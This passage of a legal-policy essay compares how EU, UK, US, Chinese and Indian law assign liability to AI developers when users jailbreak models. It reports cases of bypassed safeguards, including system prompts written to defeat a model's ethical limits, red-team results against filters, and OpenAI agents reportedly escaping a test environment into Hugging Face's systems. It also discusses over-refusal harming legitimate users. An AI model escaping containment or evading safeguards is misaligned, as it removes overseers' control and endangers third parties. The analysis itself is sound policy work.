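For harm other than copying, the biggest change in EU law is the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. It makes clear that software is a product, even when it is an AI system running on the developer's servers. It excludes free and open-source software only if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, so the exclusion may not protect a company that gives away a model to attract business.

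A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. If a defect results from a missing security update that the manufacturer could have supplied, the manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that the product was safe when first sold. A developer that hosts its own model can nearly always supply such an update, so an unfixed jailbreak could count against the developer for as long as the model stays in service.

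Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third person's act together cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in the product. In the United States, a developer could argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause, but that argument should be much weaker under the directive once the victim has proved that a defect contributed to the damage.

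Proving the defect could still be difficult. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use a product, and the preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable", such as a lapse of concentration or a child's behaviour. A developer would argue that a criminal spending hours deceiving a model is very different from these examples. The victim would answer that the safeguards are partly meant to resist deception. The directive also exempts a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence helps if the jailbreak is of a completely new kind, but not much if it is a variation on a known one.

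The directive makes evidence easier to obtain. A court can order a developer to disclose its records if the claim is plausible, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. These powers partly address the secrecy about testing that Kierans and colleagues criticise.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, however. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. The hacked company in case C therefore can't claim. If it were a hospital and the break-in shut down its equipment, a patient injured as a result could claim.

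The company would have to rely on each country's own law of negligence. The EU had planned an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims, but Kierans and colleagues note that it abandoned the proposal in early 2025. The United Kingdom has kept its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the EU's previous product liability directive, and it is unclear how far the act covers software.

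### The AI Act and resistance to jailbreaks

The EU's AI Act regulates developers before anyone is harmed. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to models with "systemic risk". According to Kierans and colleagues, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others.

Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

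A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Under its safety chapter, developers should have safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. How robust they must be depends partly on how the developer releases the model. The chapter covers risks such as biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, so it is relevant to case C. Under the copyright chapter, which is relevant to case A, developers should take proportionate technical measures against outputs that infringe copyright and forbid infringing uses in their terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

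The AI Act gives victims no right to damages, but they can cite it in claims under other laws. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. The developer could dispute whether the AI Act's duties on systemic risk are such requirements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signed it and then ignored its own jailbreak tests would find it hard to argue that it had been careful.

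### Cases A and C compared with US law

In case A, a developer's safeguards can help it in all three legal systems, but their quality matters much more in Europe. The table covers claims about the user's copy, not the copy inside the model. The EU column assumes that the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's test and that national courts apply it to memorised novels.

| Facts | US contributory claim | EU claim under Szpunar's test | UK claim for authorising |
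|---|---|---|---|
| The model recites the novel on request, with no filter | Fails without encouragement or tailoring | Likely to succeed | Arguable |
| A new jailbreak defeats a good filter | Fails | Likely to fail | Likely to fail |
| The developer knows of a jailbreak and ignores an easy fix | Fails | Likely to succeed | Arguable |

A US developer that ignores an easy fix can still face direct and vicarious claims. A European developer may have to pay for the copy inside the model even if its filter is excellent. A developer that offers the same model everywhere will probably build its filter to European standards, because running a worse one for US users would save it little.

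In Case C, by contrast, the hacked company may do better in the United States, where it can argue in negligence that the developer should have foreseen the jailbreak. English courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate wrong unless the defendant created the danger, had control over the wrongdoer or had taken responsibility for protecting the victim. The company could argue that a developer creates a danger by releasing a model that writes attack code, but it would face a further obstacle if its losses were purely financial.

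If an employee had read the hacker's conversations and left the hacker's account open, a US court might infer from that near-certain knowledge that the employee intended to help. An English court would also look for a common design, which an employee who only wanted to keep a good customer may not have shared. In the EU, the hacked company's best argument could come from the AI Act. The developer of a highly capable model must now test whether users can jailbreak it for cyberattacks, and the results would show what the developer knew.

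## China and India

Chinese courts already apply a test like the one Szpunar proposed for the EU, examining what precautions an AI provider took. In one case, the provider had a filter that users could get round. India's safe harbour looks more like the American one, but since February 2026 companies that offer AI image tools have had to control what those tools produce to keep its protection.

### Notice and "should have known"

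The National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020) generally makes people liable for harm they cause to others through fault. It also has two rules for online services whose users break the law.

Article 1195 is a notice rule. The victim sends the service her real identity and preliminary evidence of the wrong. The service must forward the notice to the user and promptly take "necessary measures", such as deleting or blocking the material. If it is too slow, it shares liability with the user, but only for the additional damage caused by the delay.

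Under Article 1197, a service that knows or should have known that a user is infringing someone's rights, and fails to take necessary measures, is jointly liable with the user even if it has received no notice.

In 2012, the Supreme People's Court limited the "should have known" standard for online copyright cases. Without limits, the standard could require a service to check everything. According to Stanford CIS's *WILMAP*, a database of internet liability law, under the court's interpretation services have no duty to monitor actively, and are not at fault if they take reasonable and effective technical measures and still cannot discover the infringement. A service that profits directly from infringing material must take more care.

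Platforms must also take more care with popular works. In 2014 a Beijing appeal court held Baidu liable for books that users had uploaded to its document-sharing site. Baidu counted how often people viewed each document, so it could have checked the copyright status of any document whose views passed a certain number. By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose logs show hundreds of attempts to extract one novel could hardly argue that it had no reason to investigate.

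### The Guangzhou case and the keyword filter

Ultraman is a Japanese superhero owned by Tsuburaya Productions. In late December 2023, the character's exclusive Chinese licensee found that a website called Tab generated images of him when users typed his name. Tab also generated altered versions on request, such as "Ultraman with long hair". The licensee sued, and on 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) held Tab's operator directly liable, possibly the first such ruling against a generative AI service anywhere.

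The operator sent users' requests to another company's model, and argued that China's 2023 rules on generative AI services did not apply to it because it had not trained the model. KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* explains that the court rejected this argument because the rules also cover companies that offer AI through someone else's software. The court held the operator liable for the images the model generated, but refused to order it to delete Ultraman material from the training data, which the operator did not control.

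By the time of the trial, the operator had started blocking certain keywords, but users could still generate Ultraman with other words associated with him. The court ordered the operator to take further measures so that ordinary users could not get substantially similar pictures with any Ultraman-related prompt.

The court considered fault only when it turned to damages. It found that the operator had been careless in three ways:

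- It had no channel through which copyright owners could complain.
- It did not warn users, in its terms or elsewhere, against infringing other people's rights.
- It did not label its pictures as AI-generated.

The damages were RMB 10,000, or about $1,400. The weak filter led to the wider order but was not among the three failures that justified the damages. A provider with the same filter but also a complaints page, a warning and labels might therefore have had to improve the filter without paying damages.

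Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *China GenAI Litigation Update*, describe the finding of infringement as close to strict liability, because the court did not consider what the operator knew or could control, or what part the user had played. That rule would be harsh on a developer whose model someone has jailbroken. However, the people who tested Tab did not have to defeat much of a safeguard, and the court said it did not want to overburden AI providers.

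### The Hangzhou case and users' own models

The same licensee also sued a platform in Hangzhou where users could train LoRAs, small add-ons that make a general image model reliably draw a particular character or style. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained LoRAs on them and shared those LoRAs, which let other people generate Ultraman too.

In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable as a contributor because it should have known about the infringement and did too little to prevent it. The court found that the platform had not infringed directly, since users had supplied the pictures, written the prompts and published the results, and there was no evidence that the platform had conspired with them. An appeal court upheld the decision that December.

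Hogan Lovells lists the facts that determined how much care the platform owed:

- It ran a commercial service adapted to particular uses, so it should have understood what people were making.
- Ultraman is famous, and the platform's homepage displayed the infringing models under "Recommendations" and "IP Works".
- A LoRA reproduces its character consistently, whereas the results of an ordinary prompt are harder to predict.
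- The platform sold memberships and credits, and rewarded users for publishing models.
- Its terms said that it would not review uploads, and its complaint channel was hard to find.

The platform argued that it had copyright clauses in its user agreement and a system for removing material after a notice, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*. The court still refused it the safe harbour. After the lawsuit began, the platform blocked some of the content and started checking for copyright problems, which the court took as proof that it could have done so earlier. The licensee had asked for RMB 300,000 and received RMB 30,000.

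The third factor is the most interesting for jailbreaks. A prompt that produces a novel once in a thousand attempts is hard for a developer to find, but one that works every time and circulates on a public forum is easier to find, and so more like a LoRA. The law professor Xiong Qi argues in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025), an article on AI platforms and copyright, that a provider can be required to change the model's parameters if a particular prompt consistently reproduces infringing content.

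### A platform that took enough care

In November 2025 a court in Shanghai cleared a platform on facts much like those of the Hangzhou case. A user had trained a LoRA on pictures of Medusa, a character in a Chinese animated series, and published it. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the court held the user directly liable but not the platform, because the platform had a complaint mechanism and copyright terms and there was no evidence that it was at fault.

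| Court | Where the character came from | What the provider had done | Result for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, 2024 | The model | Added a weak keyword filter, but no complaint channel, warning or labels | Directly liable, RMB 10,000 |
| Hangzhou, 2024 | Pictures uploaded by users | Promoted the infringing models, and acted only after the lawsuit | Liable as a contributor, RMB 30,000 |
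| Shanghai, 2025 | Pictures uploaded by a user | Set up a complaint mechanism and copyright terms | Not liable |

Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, see a consensus in these rulings that a platform is not a direct infringer when users upload the material, write the prompts and publish the results. They say the platform does not have to screen everything beforehand but must take reasonable care, which can include blocking prompts and filtering keywords. This describes the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases well, but it does not cover the Guangzhou case, where users uploaded nothing. In case A, the novel also comes from the provider's model. Chinese courts do not have to follow each other's decisions, so a judge in case A could follow either the Guangzhou ruling or the Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings.

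### The Supreme People's Court's opinions

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes. They guide judges in applying existing law and do not create new law. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that liability for AI-related wrongs now requires fault unless a statute provides otherwise. To decide whether a company was at fault, judges should consider the risks, the precautions it took and how far it could foresee and control the harm. The fault requirement makes the stricter reading of the Guangzhou ruling harder to defend, at least for damages.

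Under the opinions, anyone who deliberately uses prompts to induce a system to generate infringing content that harms others can also be liable, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). That describes most jailbreaks aimed at a victim. The provider can still be liable alongside the user if it was also at fault.

For harm to reputation, privacy or similar personal rights, the court adapted the notice rule in Article 1195. After a proper notice, the provider must take necessary measures, such as no longer generating the infringing content, as the court's newspaper explains in *以人为本智能向善* (2026). This requires more of a developer than a US takedown notice, which covers only the stored copy. The woman in case B could report the picture, and the developer would then have to prevent more like it. If the developer ignored her, it would be liable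 for the resulting harm, even if the first picture had taken an ingenious jailbreak to produce.

In copyright cases, a separate list of factors applies, including the type of service, the source of the training data, each party's role in producing the output, the precautions taken and the profits. The court deliberately left open whether training on copyrighted works is lawful. It was more lenient towards open-source developers, who may escape liability if they give away a code module and publicly explain what it does and its security risks. It is unclear whether a model's parameters count as a code module.

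Recent rulings on false statements by chatbots follow the same approach. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court cleared a provider whose chatbot had given a user wrong information. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the provider had used common industry methods to improve accuracy and had warned users about mistakes. In another case, a court ordered Baidu to apologise after its AI falsely said that a lawyer was a convicted criminal (OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026)). In both cases the model made the error without anyone trying to bypass a safeguard.

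### Criminal cases over bypassed safeguards

Chinese cases involving bypassed safeguards are mostly criminal, and the defendants are the people who bypassed them. In 2026 a court in Zhejiang sentenced six people who had modified an image model to get round its safety controls and sold obscene pictures and videos. The group had generated hundreds of thousands of images, according to the OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026).

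The Alien Chat case is less straightforward because the defendants, two developers, ran the app themselves. They had connected a companion chatbot to overseas language models. A Shanghai court found that they had written system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's messages) to bypass the models' ethical limits. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the court examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618, or 29%, as obscene.

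One of the two defendants says that he never meant to build a pornographic chatbot. The appeal court adjourned the case in January 2026 to get expert opinions on the technology, according to Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. The case shows that a deployer can be the jailbreaker. The app had already disabled the model's refusals, so users may not have needed to jailbreak it themselves.

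No Chinese court seems to have decided whether the company that trained a model must pay when a user jailbreaks it.

### India's safe harbour

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects an intermediary from liability for third-party information that it transmits or hosts. To qualify, the intermediary must either limit its role to providing access to a system that carries other people's material, or avoid starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, and selecting or modifying its contents. It must also exercise due diligence, which under rules made in 2021 includes telling users what they may not post, appointing an officer to handle complaints and removing unlawful material on time.

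An intermediary loses the protection if it conspired in, aided or induced the unlawful act, or if it has actual knowledge of unlawful material and doesn't remove it. In *Shreya Singhal* (2015), India's Supreme Court held that actual knowledge means receiving a court order or a government notification, so that companies would not have to judge millions of complaints. For copyright, the Delhi High Court held in *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016) that a sufficiently specific notice from the owner is enough, but a general awareness that users infringe is not.

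Whether a chatbot provider counts as an intermediary depends on the material in dispute, because the Act defines an intermediary in relation to a particular electronic record. An intermediary is someone who receives, stores or transmits the record for another person, or provides any service with respect to it. A chatbot provider easily fits that definition when it stores a document that a user uploaded. It may also fit when its model writes an answer, since "provides any service" is broad. But being an intermediary is not enough for protection under Section 79. The answer is hard to describe as third-party information, and the model surely selects what the transmission contains, since it generates every word. The section's wording therefore probably leaves the provider unprotected for what its model writes, though no Indian court seems to have settled the point.

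India's rules on synthetic content, in force since 20 February 2026, rest on the assumption that companies offering generative tools can be intermediaries. They cover audio, pictures and video that people could mistake for a real person or event. A company whose tool makes such material must label it and use reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful material, including sexual images of people who have not consented. The rules also cut the time for obeying a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three, and for acting on a complaint about an intimate image from 24 hours to two.

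In case B, the Indian developer would therefore have to show that its safeguards were reasonable, and one successful jailbreak would not prove them unreasonable. But these requirements are conditions for keeping a safe harbour, and ministers cannot use rules to grant protection that the Act withholds. Even if a developer met all of them, Section 79 might not cover a picture its own model made.

### Case A with a keyword filter

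Suppose the developer in case A blocks any prompt containing the novel's title. The user instead describes the plot and names the main characters, and the model outputs most of the book.

In the United States, the novelist's contributory claim would fail however poor the filter was, because the developer did not intend the copying.

A Chinese court would have to consider how effective the filter was. The Guangzhou order suggests that blocking a title is not enough when obvious alternatives still work, so the developer should expect an order to improve the filter. Whether it also owes damages depends on fault. A famous novel, a trick that works reliably and a fee for each request would all increase the care it owed. The novelist could also argue that an output filter would have recognised her text however the user asked for it. The developer would answer that it has no general duty to monitor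 and that it took the measures common in its industry. On these facts she has the better argument, because the user avoided the filter easily.

She would probably lose her claim for damages if the developer had also filtered outputs and the user had got the text in a code that no practical filter would recognise. Under the 2012 interpretation, a developer is not at fault if it takes reasonable and effective measures that still miss an infringement. A court that followed Guangzhou might still order the developer to block the code once the developer knew about it.

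India's synthetic-content rules would not help the novelist, because they do not cover plain text. If the developer counted as a protected intermediary, it could rely on the *MySpace* decision until she sent it a specific notice. If not, she would sue under ordinary copyright law, and the court would first have to decide whether the developer or the user made the copy.

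## What developers are pushed to build and to monitor

A developer usually offers the same model in many countries, so one set of safeguards and procedures has to satisfy all these laws. The table shows how the main rules treat eight things a developer could do. It covers US law except where it names another legal system, and "contributory copyright" means the rule since *Cox*.

| What the developer does | Rules that reward it | Rules that are mostly indifferent | Rules under which it may backfire |
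|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the model before release | Negligence; defective design; the EU's AI Act, for the most capable models | Contributory copyright | Negligence, if the developer found a risk and left it alone |
| Filters prompts and outputs | Negligence; EU and Chinese copyright law | Contributory copyright, except as evidence of discouragement; Section 230 | Vicarious liability, because filters help prove control |
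| Patches known jailbreaks | Negligence; the EU's product liability directive | Contributory copyright | Negligence in a later case, because the patch shows foresight |
| Logs conversations | Negligence; direct infringement, if the log shows a user defeating a refusal | Contributory copyright | Aiding and abetting, if an employee reads about a planned crime and lets the user continue |
| Closes accounts | Aiding and abetting; negligence; Section 512 | Section 230 | Vicarious liability, because closures help prove control |
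| Acts on notices | Section 512 and the EU's hosting rule, for stored outputs; China's notice rule | Section 230; contributory copyright, unless courts follow *Grecco* | Hardly any, since the danger lies in ignoring notices |
| Keeps its marketing careful | Inducement; vicarious liability | Section 230 | None, though exaggerated safety claims invite suits for misrepresentation |
| Keeps the model's weights (its parameters) private | Negligence, because the developer can still fix the model | Contributory copyright | Vicarious liability, because a host can supervise its users |

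Negligence law gives a developer a reason to do nearly everything on this list, while contributory copyright law mainly requires the developer to be careful about what it says and what it builds specifically for infringers. Having a lawyer check advertisements and support replies costs far less than running a good filter.

### Why Cox gives developers little reason to act

Justice Sotomayor criticized the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox* for removing internet providers' reason to act against infringement. She wrote that Cox was now "free to abandon its current policy" of responding to it.

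An AI developer could make the same calculation about a filter that stops a model from reproducing novels. The filter costs money to run and occasionally annoys a customer who wanted a lawful quotation. If the model has plenty of lawful uses and the developer hasn't encouraged anyone to infringe, the developer should defeat the contributory claim with or without the filter.

The majority did credit Cox's efforts, saying that it had "repeatedly discouraged" infringement, but did not say that Cox would have lost without them. A developer with a working filter can say much the same about its own efforts, which would help if a claimant found an email that sounded like encouragement. The filter is therefore most useful to a company whose marketing is already risky.

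Developers also have reasons to filter that *Cox* did not affect, including direct and vicarious claims and the stricter rules in Europe and China. A provider that has promised to cover copyright claims against its business customers saves money whenever a filter prevents one. These reasons are probably enough to make a large developer with customers abroad filter, but they are much weaker for a small American company that charges a flat fee and has made no such promise.

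### Testing, and the records it leaves

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of tort liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. Suppose a developer's testers find that a jailbreak produces working attack code one time in five. If the developer releases the model anyway and a hacker uses the jailbreak, the victim's lawyers can ask for the test report and show it to a jury. Without the test, they would have to hire an expert to reconstruct what the developer could have learned. Testing therefore increases the developer's legal risk, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Publishing the result may increase that risk further, because every other potential claimant can read it.

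Negligence law has a partial answer because it also holds a developer responsible for what it should have known. If every other large developer attacks its own models before release, one that doesn't is careless, and having no record of a danger won't protect it. This works best for familiar dangers. Ramakrishnan is mainly worried about "novel and poorly understood risks", for which there may be no accepted test that a developer could be blamed for skipping. Jailbreaks are well known, so his argument seems weaker for an ordinary jailbreak than for a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to look for.

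Ramakrishnan also suggests a change in the law that would make ignorance less useful to developers. In product liability, a victim can sometimes rely on the malfunction itself as evidence of a defect. He would extend that idea to negligence, so that a claimant could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model behaved much like a criminal or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. The victim would then depend less on the developer's test reports. But a jailbroken model may not have malfunctioned in this sense, since people can hardly expect it to resist every deception.

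A patch is less likely than testing to be used as evidence against a developer. Federal courts generally don't let a claimant use a repair made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or that its product was defective. If a developer closes a jailbreak the day after a break-in, the victim generally can't use the patch to prove either. A claimant could still use it to show that a fix was feasible, if the developer denies that, or that the developer foresaw a later variation of the jailbreak.

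### Monitoring, and who reads the alerts

Monitoring users creates a more awkward choice, because an employee who reads about a planned crime gives the company the knowledge that aiding and abetting requires. The arithmetic also makes monitoring difficult. Suppose a service has 10 million users and one in 10,000 is planning a serious crime, which makes 1,000 people. Its software flags 90% of them, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 criminals and 99,990 innocent users, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts belongs to a criminal. (These figures are invented.)

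With odds like those, an automatic flag gives the developer far less than near-certain knowledge, but an employee's review can provide it. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer software that blocks the request automatically and tells nobody. That would be reasonable for a single request for attack code, but a poor response to someone planning a shooting, because a person should read what he wrote and perhaps call the police.

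Negligence law pushes the other way, since a jury may think it careless to build a monitoring system and ignore its alerts. The families in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits make that kind of allegation. A developer that doesn't monitor at all avoids both problems only if a jury accepts that a reasonable company would not have monitored either, which becomes harder to believe as monitoring becomes normal. The law seems right to be harshest on a company that reads alerts and does nothing, so the safest course for a large developer is probably to review the most serious ones and act on them promptly.

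### How well safeguards resist jailbreaks

A court deciding what precautions were reasonable needs to know what safeguards can achieve. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work on a whole range of forbidden requests, in every system it had examined. Finding one for biological misuse took its testers about 10 minutes in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

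Anthropic has published results for filters that screen prompts and outputs for dangerous content, mainly about weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computation needed for its answers by 23.7%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four people got through all eight levels within about a week. The company reported that a successor system, described in January 2026, refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

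Other models have been much easier to break. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that the British security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks, assassinations and biological weapons.

These tests used different methods, so their results can't be used to rank the developers. They suggest that a well-funded developer can stop most crude attempts and make an expert work for hours, but cannot guarantee that every attempt will fail. A duty to prevent every jailbreak would therefore amount to strict liability.

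The best results also concern weapons, where few innocent people need the forbidden answer. Filtering would be harder in case C, because a hacker and a security engineer may ask for the same code. A jury shouldn't assume that a developer could have blocked attack code as reliably as it blocks questions about nerve gas.

### Privacy and wrongful refusals

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. If a developer logs those conversations for safety, a thief could steal them, the police could obtain them with a warrant, and opposing lawyers could demand them in a lawsuit. In the newspapers' case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. The court later ordered it to give the newspapers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.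 Most of the people who wrote them presumably had nothing to do with the dispute.

A developer could keep flagged conversations and quickly delete the rest. That protects most users' privacy, but the software will miss some successful jailbreaks, and neither side may then be able to prove what happened in those conversations. Human review also intrudes on privacy. In the invented example, employees who checked every alert would read the conversations of about 100,000 innocent people to find 900 criminals.

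Even a low rate of wrongful refusals affects many people. If a service handled a billion ordinary requests a day, refusing an extra 0.38% of them would mean 3.8 million more refusals, and an extra 0.05% would mean 500,000. Some of those users would lose a minute rewording a question, but others might be nurses asking about overdoses or engineers trying to repair a vulnerable network before somebody attacks it.

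Those users rarely have a legal claim, whereas the hacked company in case C does. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits will therefore refuse too much. Competition partly corrects this because frustrated customers can leave, but they may switch to a developer with weaker safeguards.

### A negligence standard for copyright

The copyright scholar Oren Bracha has proposed a negligence standard for copyright. Liability would depend on whether a company took reasonable care to avoid infringement, and its intent would no longer decide the case. Under this standard, the developer in case A would probably lose if it blocked only the novel's title, but would probably win if it also screened outputs for long passages.

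A negligence standard would restore the incentive that *Cox* removed and bring American law closer to the test Szpunar has proposed for the EU. It would also be more lenient on developers than direct infringement, which requires no fault. Copyright owners might therefore support negligence as a replacement for the *Cox* rule but oppose it as a replacement for strict liability. Developers would have the opposite preference.

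A drawback of filters is that they can detect 100 matching words but can't easily distinguish a critic's fair quotation from a reader's attempt to avoid buying the book. If developers were liable for carelessly blocking too little, but nobody could sue them for blocking too much, they would probably block the critic too. A workable standard would need to count the loss of lawful uses as part of the burden of a precaution, as an ordinary negligence calculation does.

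The proposal remains an academic one, and no bill in Congress appears to adopt it. Lower courts can't apply it to contributory liability while *Cox* stands, so Congress would have to pass a law or the Supreme Court would have to change its position.

### Certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that the government authorise private bodies to inspect developers that choose to take part. A developer that met a heightened standard of care would receive a certificate protecting it from tort liability when users misused its models.

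Ball lists resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that a private certification system could encourage. He proposes certifying companies instead of individual models, partly because developers now update models almost weekly. This approach suits the problem of jailbreaks, since a certificate for one version would be little evidence of how safe the version a hacker used a month later was. Several private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

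The scheme has an advantage over ordinary negligence because a developer could earn protection by showing an inspector its worst test results, instead of worrying that a claimant would use them to prove what it knew. That answers much of Ramakrishnan's concern about perverse incentives. Ramakrishnan also wants government institutions or neutral outside experts to check developers' work, but in addition to negligence law, while Ball would have developers accept inspection in place of liability.

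That swap would leave some victims worse off. In case C, the hacked company would have no tort claim against a certified developer, even if a slightly better filter would have prevented the break-in. In case A, the novelist would probably keep her claim, because Ball limits the protection to torts and leaves other statutory liability in place. Whether the swap is justified would depend on the quality of the inspections. Developers that can choose their inspector have an obvious reason to choose a lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom", but they would have to work very well to justify taking away a victim's claim.

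Ball also accepts that developers of open-weight models often could not guarantee these safeguards. In 2025 he thought the benefits of such models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change.

His plan would need legislation. It shares part of its aim with the White House's proposed framework for limiting state AI laws, but senators who want more lawsuits against AI companies are likely to oppose it.

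### The Senate's push for more liability

On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by "rogue" AI agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when the models are misused. The chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, said, "if you break it, you pay for it" (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

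In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident dominated the hearing, although it was not a jailbreak. An advocacy group has sued OpenAI over it in California, seeking an injunction instead of damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Hawley's bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, could still apply to jailbreaks. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it by 1 October. According to 葉, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly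 cause damage or loss through hacking.

The words "should have known" matter for developers' incentives because a developer could not escape liability by declining to test its agent for hacking skills. The bill could also help the company in case C if it lets victims sue for purely financial losses, which state negligence law often doesn't cover. But the bill is aimed at agents, so if the model only wrote the code and the user ran it, the developer would argue that no agent had hacked anybody.

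The criminal penalties Murphy wants executives to face, including prison, are harder to justify. A developer can make an honest mistake about whether a filter is good enough, and the threat of prison would push executives toward even more refusals. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the hearing that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent can limit it. He preferred to build on state tort and consumer protection law, and urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

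Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were less enthusiastic. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, as President Trump has. The Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews. OpenAI said it would work with Hawley on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not endorse his bill. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

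Open-weight models would be a particular problem under the bill, because a developer may install reasonable safeguards that someone else then removes. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this. Both Anthropic and Nvidia have a commercial interest in the question, because Anthropic sells access to models it keeps private and Nvidia gains from selling chips to everyone.

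Hawley took a broader approach in an earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025. It would let federal and state attorneys general and private parties bring product liability claims against developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *AI LEAD Act*, argues that this would put safety ahead of releasing products quickly. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it would set back American AI and the economy.

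Two other federal efforts overlap with these bills. On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Meanwhile Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a duty of care for the developers of the most advanced models. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and the government could block some releases (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That duty might cover a jailbreak that helped someone build a biological weapon, but not one that produced a novel or a sexual picture.

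### Florida's plan

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to punish companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. He announced the plan on 8 September 2026 with Mark Glass, who heads the state's law enforcement department, according to WFTV's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* (2026).

Attorney General Uthmeier's plan would apply to companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) lists the penalties as heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of the company's activity in the state.

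An outside monitor could do more good than a fine, because with access to the company's tests and alerts it could see whether safeguards were improving. Much also depends on how the law would define a chatbot's part in a crime. If answering a question were enough for liability, a developer could face suspension over a jailbreak that no reasonable filter would have caught. But the developer's safeguards would help its defence if prosecutors also had to prove that it had been reckless.

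The test of practical control could also reward developers for giving up control, as vicarious liability does. A developer that publishes its model's weights controls the design and training, but not how strangers deploy the model or set its safeguards. It might therefore escape the penalties if courts required control over design, training, deployment and safeguards.

Florida's legislature would have to pass the plan, and Congress could then override it. In September, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would displace state AI laws, but they had published no text and it was unclear how far the bill would override those laws.
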